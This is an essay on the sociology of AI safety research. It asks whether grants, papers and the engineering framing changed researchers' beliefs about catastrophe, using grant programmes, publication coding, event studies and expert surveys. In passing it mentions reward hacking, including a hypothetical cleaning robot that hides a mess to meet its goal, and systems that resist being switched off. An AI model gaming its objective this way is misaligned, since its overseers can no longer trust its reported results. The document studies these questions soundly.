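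The institute's introduction to the call warned that AI might replace humans "on the job market and perhaps altogether", and that the arrival of human-level AI could be the last big event in human history. The suggested topics were much more ordinary, and included proofs that software meets its specification, legal liability for autonomous systems and labour market forecasts. Every applicant therefore had the chance to read about catastrophe too, so if a grantee later became worried, the engineering topics would not be the only possible cause.

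The Future of Life Institute gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if its abilities came to greatly exceed current ones. Work on near-term problems also qualified if the solutions were likely to be important first steps towards solving long-term ones. A roboticist applying for a grant had good reason to write that her project mattered for the long term, whatever she privately thought. Her application would show what she said about the future of AI and when, but she would have said it to a panel that was scoring her on it.

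Nearly 300 people applied. The institute chose 37 projects and planned to spend about $7 million on them, including $1,186,000 that Open Philanthropy added because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) describes some of the winners. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI was to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, was to make AI systems explain their decisions, and said she was glad to have the chance to make robots more transparent. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association for AI, wanted learning systems to notice when they could not cope with a new situation. These topics are some evidence of what worried the three researchers, and the fact that the same programme funded them adds almost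 nothing to it.

The institute required grantees to report their progress once a year. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the first year and a half, and counts 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. It contains no figures on what the grantees believed before or after. Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more concerned about proposals that "nominally address" AI safety while the researchers carry on with work they would have done anyway. It avoided naming specific projects to protect reputations, so outsiders can't tell how many it had in mind.

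Eight of the grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who Open Philanthropy thought would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects without the money. Many of them had probably worried about catastrophe for years. Anyone who treated all 37 projects as a sample of researchers drawn into safety by engineering problems would be counting both these people and roboticists who had only found a new funder.

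Each full proposal had to list all the applicant's publications and briefly explain how the project fitted into their current research. Anyone with access to the files could check whether a grantee had really changed topic in 2015, but not whether their beliefs had changed.

### Open Philanthropy's grants and fellowships

Open Philanthropy, which Amodei and Steinhardt advised, explained its motive in a 2016 statement by Holden Karnofsky. He made the risks of advanced AI a major priority because he thought that misuse or an accident could cause a global catastrophe. Much of the near-term aim was to get more people, particularly those with strong technical backgrounds, thinking about how to prevent one. He also argued that work on the technical problems of the time could build a community that would eventually tackle the longer-term dangers, and that this would be difficult without concrete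 problems to offer. This is close to the claim that engineering work changes minds, but Karnofsky did not say whether he expected to win over sceptics like Ben or to give people like Anna something to do.

Some of the academic money went to researchers whose views were already public. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to help Stuart Russell start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell had already been warning about the dangers of advanced AI, so the grant cannot have converted him. But it may have paid for students whose views nobody had recorded.

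The organisation's AI fellowship was for doctoral students in AI and machine learning, who were much earlier in their careers. Open Philanthropy announced the first class in 2018 and committed about $1.1 million over five years to seven students. It looked for academic excellence, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research. That last requirement comes close to selecting for prior concern. If a former fellow signed the 2023 statement on extinction, the most likely explanation would be that they were already concerned when Open Philanthropy chose them.

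Before it launched its programme, and before *Concrete Problems* appeared, Open Philanthropy also collected views that might have served as a baseline. It asked 35 AI researchers whom it did not know well for a conversation, deliberately seeking out sceptics, and 25 agreed. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, and most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question. But the conversations were confidential, and a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk. Those who agreed were speaking to a foundation that was about to spend money in their field, which may have made them less willing to dismiss its main worry.

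Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has spent more than $205 million on the transition to very powerful AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

### The National Science Foundation's programme

The National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds university research, came closest to a pure engineering framing. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023) offered $20 million over two years, with about nine awards a year. Smaller awards were worth up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Only American universities and non-profit research organisations could apply.

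The programme description covers machines that have learned part of their behaviour from data, such as self-driving cars and medical systems. Researchers had to state precisely what safety meant for their system and provide evidence that the system achieved it. The faults listed include crashes, misplaced confidence on unfamiliar data and "competently achieving unintended objectives". The last of these would cover both a cleaning robot that hides the mess and Bostrom's paperclip factory, but the description does not mention extinction.

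Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the programme and classified the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The foundation was paying to prevent a catastrophe, but a professor who read the call and won an award could regard the money as funding for better autopilots. The programme's rules also barred employees of Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, from joining a proposal or writing a letter of support for one.

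NSF tried to exclude one kind of relabelling by refusing to consider proposals that made systems safer mainly as a by-product of making them more accurate. This rule might stop an image recognition group from adding the word "safe" to its usual application. NSF could not use it to identify people who had worked on safety in the ordinary sense for decades, and had no reason to.

Such people seem to have won most of the awards. The first eleven, worth $10.9 million, included projects on power grids, home robots and rare situations that cause driving software to fail, according to NSF. One at Harvard was on the safety of generative AI in the "near and long term". *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report from the grantees' meeting in Philadelphia in February 2025, recorded that most of them came from three fields: the study of software-controlled physical machines, control theory, and formal methods,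 which use mathematics to prove that software does what its designers specified. Control engineers already had a technical definition of safety. A system is safe if, once it starts in a permitted set of states, it never leaves that set, so that a small drone, for example, never hits the ceiling.

Participants at the meeting talked about "avoiding catastrophic failures", but *Science of Safe AI* explains that they thought whether a failure was catastrophic depended on the setting. Their examples of harm included a robot spilling water in the home of someone who needs care and a fleet of self-driving cars all making the same mistake. Searching their papers for the word "catastrophic" would turn up many people like Elif. Moshe Vardi, who reluctantly signed the 2023 pause letter, was an invited speaker and talked about verifying systems that contain learned components.

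| Programme | Money | Who could apply | What applicants read about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About $7 million for 37 projects | Researchers at universities and non-profits, independent researchers | Everything from job losses to the replacement of humanity |
| Open Philanthropy AI fellowship, 2018 class | About $1.1 million for seven students | Doctoral students in AI and machine learning | Long-term, large-scale effects of AI |
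| NSF, 2023 and 2024 | $20 million planned | American universities and non-profit research organisations | Unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings |

### How much money it takes to change a scientist's topic

A grant might still change minds indirectly, if it moves a researcher from a harmless topic to one that turns out to be alarming. *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, examines how readily scientists change topics. Myers compared the subjects of targeted calls for research from the US National Institutes of Health with scientists' earlier work. Scientists tended to apply when the subject was close to what they already did, and Myers estimated that it takes a substantial amount of money to make a scientist change direction even slightly.

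The 2015 grants were small for a research group. Many ran for three years and averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. The institute had originally advertised project grants of $100,000 to $500,000, but later told finalists that asking for less than $100,000 would improve their chances. Open Philanthropy thought this pressure may have contributed to the withdrawal of some strong proposals from leading institutions. If Myers's result carries over, few established researchers would have moved far from their existing topics for such sums, and most of those who accepted were already close to the subject or could describe their work as if they were. An NSF award of $800,000 over three years, or about $267,000 a year, could have drawn people further from their topics.

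The result may not apply well to machine learning. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment and years of training, while a machine learning researcher can sometimes start with a new dataset and the same computers. Students can switch even more easily, because they have no established line of work to abandon.

Students can also bring their supervisors with them. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its answers, is popular with safety funders. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on why some language researchers had taken it up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The passage is a joke, but the researchers did change topic, and they could do so without changing their minds about extinction.

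### Career advice, forums and prizes

Grants are only part of what draws people into the field. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang studied the wider community, in research that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy announced as a talk by Ahmed. They qualitatively analysed four ways the community spreads and develops its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now) had merged into a single community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge.

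Ahmed and her colleagues say money played a large part in this. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for many organisations and projects that strengthened the community and spread its ideas to outsiders. The fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's company later that year, but the community carried on. By then its members had taken jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they could continue to influence how others thought about AI.

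To show how someone joins the field, they imagined a computer science student who is uneasy about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on web forums and decides to make a career of reducing AI risk. She then takes a job building language models and, in her spare time, reads technical papers on making them safer. If most entrants follow this path, they encounter Bostrom's argument before the engineering problems, so the engineering framing can at most mobilise people who are already concerned.

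A study of a community's shared practices cannot show how many entrants follow this route or explain any one member's views. The reading group may have changed the student's mind, or she may have joined because she was already half persuaded. Without a baseline or a comparison group, nobody can tell which. The study also concentrated on the places where worried people gather, so it is less informative about a control engineer who wins an NSF award and never visits the forums.

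### Comparing funded applicants with those who just missed out

The best way to test whether grants change beliefs would be to compare applicants who barely won funding with those who barely missed it. Review panels rank proposals and fund them in order until the money runs out. The last proposal funded is usually much like the first one rejected, and a slightly different budget would have changed the result. If the grantees were more likely to become worried about catastrophe over the next several years, the money would probably be the reason, because a taste for speculative questions should be about equally common in both groups, and both would have seen GPT-3.

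The 2015 competition came close to setting up this experiment by accident. About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding cutoff until Open Philanthropy added its money, although it later thought that some of them might have been funded anyway if the panel had cut other budgets. The proposals ranked just below those eight would be the obvious comparison group. The same records also contain an even smaller comparison. Amodei, who sat on the review panel, argued for 11 proposals in the first round, and ten went through, probably because of his support. The panel eventually funded four of the ten and rejected four, and it is unclear from Open Philanthropy's notes what happened to the other two.

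Numbers like these are too small to distinguish an effect of the grants from chance. Suppose that four of eight grantees later voice fear of a catastrophe, compared with two of eight applicants who just missed out. Even if the grants had no effect, a gap at least that large in the grantees' favour would appear about 30 per cent of the time. An investigator would need nearly 60 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 50 and 25 per cent, by the usual statistical standard. That is more than the number of projects the institute funded in 2015, so several programmes would have to pool their records.

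Even a large study comparing funded and rejected applicants would measure the effect of the money, not the framing, because everyone who applied had read the call. If the call had alarmed half of them, the study would find both groups equally alarmed.

Comparing grantees with rejected applicants can also mislead. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects it funded could have found money elsewhere, and the same may be true of some it rejected. If rejected applicants did the same work with other funds, the comparison would understate what a grant can do. But Open Philanthropy also worried that rejection might discourage talented people from working on safety at all. In that case, the two groups would differ partly because rejection discouraged some applicants, and the grant would look more effective than it was.

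The investigator would also have to choose the outcomes carefully. Grantees must work on the topic they were paid for, so their publications become informative only after the grant ends. Their public statements may also be misleading, because a researcher who hopes for a second grant may not want to contradict the funder. A confidential questionnaire, sent to both groups by someone who does not award grants, would be more reliable than publications or public statements.

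Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI safety grants. The main obstacle for outsiders is that the list of rejected applicants is private. Open Philanthropy has said it cannot share their proposals. The Future of Life Institute could still make the comparison, or let someone else make it in confidence. Its applicants in early 2015 each sent in a project summary, an explanation of why the project mattered and a CV. Most could presumably still be found and asked what they think now.

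## First publications and the order of events

Anyone can read the papers that grant applicants and other entrants went on to publish, although the applications themselves are private. A first safety paper has a date, named authors, a reference list and usually a paragraph on why the problem matters. An investigator could use these to try to distinguish people like Anna, who was worried before she started, from those like Ben, who became worried through the work, and those like Elif, who never worried.

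### Coding a first safety paper

Coding means sorting texts into categories under rules written in advance, so that a second reader would sort them the same way. For each entrant, the investigator would record the first safety paper's topic, stated reasons, co-authors and works cited. The investigator would also record when the entrant first explicitly mentioned catastrophe anywhere, including in talks, blogs and forum comments.

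Coders have to distinguish mentioning a catastrophe from taking it seriously, since a researcher may cite *Superintelligence* only to dismiss it. They should also judge the reasons a paper gives without knowing what its author said later. A coder who knows that the author signed the 2023 statement on extinction may read concern about extinction into a 2017 paper.

Here is how the coding might go for an invented robotics researcher, Farah.

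| Item | Farah's record | What a coder could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Getting one warehouse's robots to notice rearranged shelves (2017) | She works on distributional shift, as any of the five entrants might |
| Reasons given | Damaged stock and injured workers | No sign of concern about catastrophe |
| Co-authors | Her supervisor, and a student who wrote about extinction in 2015 | She had a worried colleague by 2017 |
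| Citations | *Concrete Problems* in the first paragraph, nothing by Bostrom | She had met the engineering framing by 2017 |
| First explicit mention of catastrophe | A blog post of November 2019 about losing control of advanced AI | She was concerned by late 2019 |

Farah's case looks like Ben's. She had met the framing by 2017, gave only everyday reasons for her work, and voiced a larger worry two years later. But the student who co-wrote the paper may have persuaded her. The blog post is also only the earliest mention the coder found. If someone found a 2014 forum comment in which Farah called Bostrom's argument convincing, she would become a case of prior concern, even though the first four rows of the table would stay the same.

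The result also depends on what counts as a safety paper. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) compares definitions and finds that some cover harm from AI in general, while others prioritize catastrophe. It cites Ahmed and colleagues, who describe safety practitioners as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events", and Hendrycks and his co-authors, who emphasize "long-term and long-tail risks".

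Suppose Farah published a second paper in 2020, on making sure that a very capable agent lets people switch it off. Under a broad definition, she entered the field in 2017 and became concerned later, in 2019, like Ben. Under a narrow definition, she entered in 2020, already concerned, like Anna. A narrow definition will hide most conversions like Ben's, because people count as entrants only once their research is about catastrophe.

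### One paper, two possible authors

Anna and Elif could both have written Farah's first paper, which justifies the work by the damaged stock and the injured workers. Anna would leave out extinction because she expects reviewers to dismiss it as science fiction, while the damage and injuries are Elif's only reasons for the work.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggest that researchers often leave existential risk out of their technical writing. They knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length, and they listed some possible causes. One was that most work relevant to human survival is also relevant to smaller problems, and is therefore "more likely to be explained with reference to those applications". Another was that the association with science fiction puts some academics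 off. Their report was meant to fill this gap, so they had some reason to stress it, and they gave no count of papers. But both worked in the field and were well placed to notice what their colleagues left out.

They also provide evidence for the other half of the problem, which is that researchers who are not worried about catastrophe write the same papers. Their report examines 29 research directions that might help humanity survive, including explainable systems and systems that give accurate estimates of their own confidence. They expected researchers to pursue many of these directions for reasons entirely unrelated to survival.

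If even concerned authors usually leave catastrophe out of their papers, its absence is very weak evidence about whether an author was concerned. Suppose 40 of 100 entrants were already concerned about catastrophe, and that 90 per cent of them and 99 per cent of the others don't mention it in their first safety paper. About 95 papers would then lack a mention, 36 of them by concerned authors. The lack of a mention would therefore lower the probability that an author was concerned only from 40 per cent to 38. A mention would raise it to 87 per cent, but fewer than five of the 100 papers would contain one. An investigator who took every paper without a mention as evidence that its author was initially unconcerned could later miscount 36 already concerned people as converts.

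*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) seems to be the closest anyone has come to coding motives. It collects research on the safety of "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. It covers about 360 items published from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a safety focus, and about 570 others gathered less systematically. Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if the problem of making transformative AI safe had motivated it, and left it out if someone would probably have written it anyway. A paper did not have to mention transformative AI, because they wanted to find researchers at institutions where mentioning it would seem too weird. They admitted that judging motivation was subjective.

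A commenter called Jacob, evidently Jacob Steinhardt of *Concrete Problems*, soon found an inconsistency. The database included one of Dan Hendrycks's papers but omitted another from the same year, with the same first author and four times as many citations. He thought the main difference was that the included paper had co-authors at DeepMind. He suggested that compilers who try to judge motivation may end up relying on an organisation's reputation.

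Riedel replied that Hendrycks's papers were borderline and that he would now leave them out, since he thought they would have appeared even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. Hendrycks deliberately kept existential risk implicit in his 2021 agenda. He may have had different reasons for the earlier papers, but nobody could have settled the question by reading them. Riedel also explained that by "motivation" he meant whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to safety results later, not the author's personal reasons, so even this database does not classify authors by what they believed.

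### What the maps of the literature measured

Other studies have mapped AI safety research by topic, method or collaboration. None of them codes its authors' private motives.

For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three databases for work from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas, from AI ethics to reward hacking. They adjusted their searches until about 90 per cent of a sample of results were relevant, but did not read all the papers. They found a significant increase in research from 2015, led by work on making AI decisions easier to interpret. Reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can stop a system) remained small topics. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common keywords included decision trees and fuzzy systems, both older techniques. Many of the researchers in the results were probably continuing familiar work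 that matched the search terms, much like researchers who relabel a project for a funder.

Reading papers more carefully doesn't show why researchers wrote them. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) began with 2,783 papers found up to November 2023 and kept 383 after screening and reading them. To qualify, a paper had to state a clear need for safe AI and offer something useful beyond one narrow application. The two reviewers then sorted the papers by eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, while the smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that directly discuss existential risk.

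They concluded that this breadth challenges the association of AI safety mainly with existential risk. This is true of what researchers work on. But they also used the types of risk to infer the motivations behind the research, and Critch and Krueger's observation is a reason not to. Elif might write a paper on noisy data to improve a robot, but Anna could write the same paper as a first step towards controlling something much more powerful.

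The pair's next study was larger but drew on less of each paper. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 on AI ethics, up to July 2025. They used software to group titles and abstracts by vocabulary, then coded the risks and remedies by hand. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and safety papers more with anticipated risks from AI's capabilities, though both were concerned with transparency and weak governance. Part of the contrast may come from the sample. The study added 1,397 of the safety papers to an earlier collection by searching the work of 35 organisations and selected individuals. The organisations included MIRI and the Center for AI Safety, where people would be expected to think about future dangers.

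In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship among safety and ethics researchers. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled each paper by its share of safety and ethics keywords, labelled authors in the same way, and linked co-authors. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within a group. Of the pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 per cent could be connected within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled at random.

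Studying conversion requires distinguishing safety researchers who are worried about catastrophe from those who are not. Roytburg and Miller's keywords cannot do this, because their safety list includes both "reward hacking" and "power-seeking". To make the network dense enough to analyse, they also dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection, which left 4,564 of 20,690 authors. Those dropped would include many recent entrants.

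*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 into nine approaches. It also considers what the companies have an incentive to study, and identifies three areas with few or no papers where those incentives, in its assessment, are unlikely to grow much. But, as with grants, a company's reason for funding research may differ from the researcher's reason for doing it.

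The widest of these collections, a dataset compiled in 2026, lists 323 events and 129 actors from 2005 to June 2026. The events include grants, publications and new organisations, and the compiler gave each a date, a research direction and a source. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67 per cent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 per cent. This shift could have happened without anyone in the field changing their mind, because newcomers may have had different interests. The compiler recorded recent years in more detail, and warns that the number of events reflects how much was recorded.

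Farah's 2017 paper would probably appear in only one of these collections, the one by Juric and colleagues. It is too early for Roytburg and Miller's, and too closely tied to one warehouse for either study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. Anyone tracking entrants like her would have to build a new list.

The growth of the literature is weak evidence too. Juric and colleagues date it from 2015, the year before *Concrete Problems*, while *AI Safety for Everyone* dates it from 2016. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which covers 13 leading conferences from 2000 to 2024, finds that publication sped up after 2015 in every subfield it examined. So the number of safety papers could have grown just because AI research did. An investigator would need to check whether safety's share of all AI research grew, and even a larger share would only show that more people were working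 on the subject.

### Rival causes around 2016 and 2023

If papers rarely reveal motives, the order of events might help. A researcher who became worried soon after reading *Concrete Problems* seems more likely to have been converted by it than one who became worried ten years later. But the paper appeared amid several other developments that could have had the same effect. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, includes most of the developments below.

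| Date | Event | How it might have affected researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Puts the case for catastrophe at length |
| January 2015 | A conference in Puerto Rico, followed by the open letter and grants | Makes the subject more respectable and pays for research |
| December 2015 | OpenAI's founders announce the company | Creates jobs at a laboratory that takes very advanced AI seriously |
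| March 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo defeats Lee Sedol, a leading player of the board game Go | Suggests that progress is faster than expected |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems* appears | Presents safety as a set of engineering problems |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Lets everyone try a capable language model |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and the pause letter follows | Shows another advance, and gives critics something to sign |
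| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google, and the statement on extinction appears | Makes it easier to voice an old concern |

These causes also overlap. A student who joined OpenAI's safety team in 2016 may have read the book and the paper and met some of the paper's authors in the same month. The three may have changed her mind together, so that no single one can be credited.

### What an event study would compare

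Economists use event studies to measure how a piece of news affects a share price. They estimate how the price would have moved without the news, usually from its past relationship with the rest of the market, and subtract that from the actual movement. If *Y* is the observed outcome and *Ŷ* the outcome expected without the event, the estimated effect is *Y* − *Ŷ*.

For *Concrete Problems*, *Y* could be the number of machine learning researchers who explicitly take catastrophe seriously for the first time in a given month. The investigator would estimate the trend before June 2016, extend it forward, and attribute any number above it to the paper.

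A share price can react to news within minutes, so a window of a day or two may contain only one important piece of news. Researchers take much longer to change their minds. Ben worked on reward hacking for three years before he became afraid, so a window long enough to include his change of mind would run to 2019 or later. It would also include the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI and the announcement of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full. A window of a few weeks would exclude those events but would be too short to capture a change like Ben's.

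The trend before the paper doesn't isolate its effect either, because AlphaGo's victory came only three months earlier. Suppose ten researchers a month voiced concern for the first time in 2015, twenty in the spring of 2016 and twenty in the autumn. *Concrete Problems* could account for ten of the twenty a month in the autumn, if the excitement over AlphaGo would otherwise have faded and the figure returned to ten. But the counts would be the same if the excitement had lasted on its own and the paper accounted for none.

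Comparing reinforcement learning researchers, the paper's main audience, with computer vision researchers would not separate the paper's effect from AlphaGo's, because AlphaGo was trained partly by reinforcement learning and probably impressed the same people most. By 2023 it would have been hard to find any machine learning researchers who had not seen ChatGPT.

The dates in Riedel and Deibel's database need checking, because they date a preprint by its first appearance but change the date when a journal publishes it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, is their example. It was available by 2017 and published in 2020, and a gap that long can make a paper written before GPT-3 appear to come after it. The choice of which formats to count can also reverse a trend. In the database, technical safety papers from all organisations fell from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020, but the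 total rose from 125 to 161 when blog posts and other web content were included. An event study of GPT-3 based on this database would therefore find either a fall or a rise in safety research, depending on whether it counted web content. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall in papers, and thought that some recent ones might be missing.

### Sequences within one career

The order of events can still be informative about one person, especially when it rules out an explanation. If a researcher wrote in 2014 that AI might end humanity and that people should start working on the problem, *Concrete Problems* did not give her that belief. If she then moved from work on image compression to work on side effects, citing the paper, it may well have mobilised her, though AlphaGo or a new supervisor could also have prompted the move.

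Long-lasting scepticism also helps show what changed a researcher's mind. Someone might start work on safe exploration in 2017, call talk of extinction absurd in 2019 and again in 2021, and become alarmed in April 2023. More than five years of working on engineering problems had not converted him, so GPT-4 is a better explanation. The earlier work may have made him more open to alarm, but we could not establish that without a comparison group.

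The best evidence that the framing converted someone would come from a change of mind in a quiet period. *Timeline of AI safety* describes activity in the field as steadier in 2018, after the events around *Concrete Problems* and well before ChatGPT. Suppose a researcher who had privately dismissed the danger in 2017 published two failed remedies for reward hacking, then wrote to a friend in late 2018 that the failures had made her fear more capable systems. If she had kept the same job and the same co-authors throughout, and none of them was worried, few other explanations would remain. The letter would be stronger evidence than the papers because it records her reason at the time.

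Farah's blog post is less conclusive. It came before GPT-3 and ChatGPT but nine months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and she had been working with a worried student since at least 2017. A coder who recorded only the date would miss the most useful part of the post, her account of what had worried her. She is probably closer to Ben if she wrote about robots that got around every fix she tried, and closer to Chloe if she wrote about GPT-2.

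## Surveys of researchers at different dates

Most machine learning researchers have never written about human extinction, so an investigator can't learn their views on it by coding their publications. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked thousands of them in four surveys since 2016. Each survey goes to people who have recently published at leading venues, so the group contacted changes each time. The results show how average opinion moved in the years after *Concrete Problems*, but not whether any individual changed their mind.

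### Four surveys in eight years

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey answered by 352 researchers who had published in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Their median answers gave a 20 per cent chance of an extremely good outcome and a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad one.

AI Impacts surveyed authors from the same two conferences in the summer of 2022, and its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes almost all the questions as identical. The 738 respondents again gave a median probability of 5 per cent to an extremely bad outcome, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). The third survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The questions hardly changed, but according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the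 project invited authors from six venues instead of two.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of them after excluding replies from people it had invited by mistake.

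| Date of survey | Venues | Respondents | What the question asked about | Median chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two | 352 | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, from machines that outperform people at everything | 5% |
| June–August 2022 | Two | 738 | The same | 5% |
| October 2023 | Six | 2,778 | AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
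| December 2024 | Six | 1,580 | The same as in 2023 | 10% |

The first two rows give little support to the idea that the engineering framing made the whole field more worried. *Concrete Problems* had been out for six years by summer 2022, and the median had not moved. But a survey of the whole field could easily miss a change among the few who entered safety. If 300 of the 19,874 people invited in 2024 had become concerned because of the framing, they would be 1.5 per cent of the total. With 1,580 respondents, chance alone could shift a figure near 50 per cent by 2.5 points either way.

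Opinion probably changed less than the later doubling of the median, from 5 to 10 per cent, suggests. The mean rose much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 per cent for 2023, among the 1,321 people who answered that wording of the question. In 2024 the mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined three wordings of the question in 2024, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. The median therefore only just reached 10 per cent, and would have been lower if two in every hundred respondents had answered 5 per cent instead.

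Expectations about timing changed more. Portfolio gives the year by which respondents saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The forecast moved by two years in the six years after *Concrete Problems*, then by twelve years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that interval, which suggests that many researchers reconsidered because new models surprised them, as GPT-3 had surprised Chloe. But the survey also expanded from two venues to six in that interval, so the newly invited authors may account for part of the jump. Comparing only NeurIPS and ICML authors in both years would remove that explanation.

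### Who replies, and to what question

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey for framing its question around extinction. Such a question may well make people take extinction more seriously while they answer. If so, the published percentages are too high, but an exaggeration that stayed constant between surveys would not matter much for judging whether opinion had changed. Comparing the 2022 and 2023 medians in the table is riskier, because AI Impacts asked about extinction in two different ways.

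Low response rates are a problem for both purposes. A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), put the 2023 rate at 15 per cent and suspected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI had not opened the survey. If 20 per cent of invited researchers are concerned about catastrophe, and they are twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they will make up a third of the respondents. If both groups had been equally likely to reply to the previous survey, the concerned share would appear to have risen from 20 to 33 per cent, though nobody had changed their mind.

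AI Impacts thinks the 2024 survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to compile its invitation list. Someone who became worried while working on reward hacking and then joined such a company might therefore drop out of the surveys when her answer would be most interesting.

### What the rise from 47 to 68 per cent measured

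A separate survey seems at first to show a large change of mind while the engineering framing was spreading. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that 3,030 NeurIPS and ICML authors were contacted in the autumn of 2019, and 524 of them (17 per cent) completed at least part of the questionnaire. Of these, 68 per cent thought AI safety should have more priority than it had, compared with 47 per cent in the 2016 survey.

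The two groups were answering different questions because the surveys defined safety research differently. The 2016 questionnaire defined it as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, beyond what researchers already achieve by making the systems more capable. Its examples included research on long-term existential risks. Zhang and colleagues consulted people who worked in AI safety, then redefined safety research as work aimed at making AI more robust and trustworthy and getting it to behave as its operator intends.

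The 2019 wording is close to the engineering framing, and Elif, who wants warehouse robots to stop breaking things, would have little reason to object to it. She might have hesitated over the 2016 definition, either because she thought existential risk was nonsense or because she expected better robots to be safer anyway. Part of the rise may therefore show only that more researchers support safety when someone describes it to them as reliability. That would be useful to anyone trying to recruit them, but it is not evidence that they had begun to fear a catastrophe.

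AI Impacts also mentions that in the 2019 survey, the median answer to a question similar to the one about extremely bad outcomes was 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in 2016. The wording of that question had changed too, so the drop doesn't show that researchers had become less worried. But anyone who treats the 68 per cent as a measure of concern about catastrophe has to explain why the same group of respondents put the danger so low.

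The field seems to have become more supportive of safety research, since the changed definition probably doesn't account for the whole rise. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as almost identical to those of 2016 and 2022, and the 2024 survey, in which 72 per cent wanted more safety research, was also very similar. Respondents were also judging priority relative to the present. Safety research had grown since 2016, so a researcher whose preferred amount stayed the same would have become less likely to ask for more.

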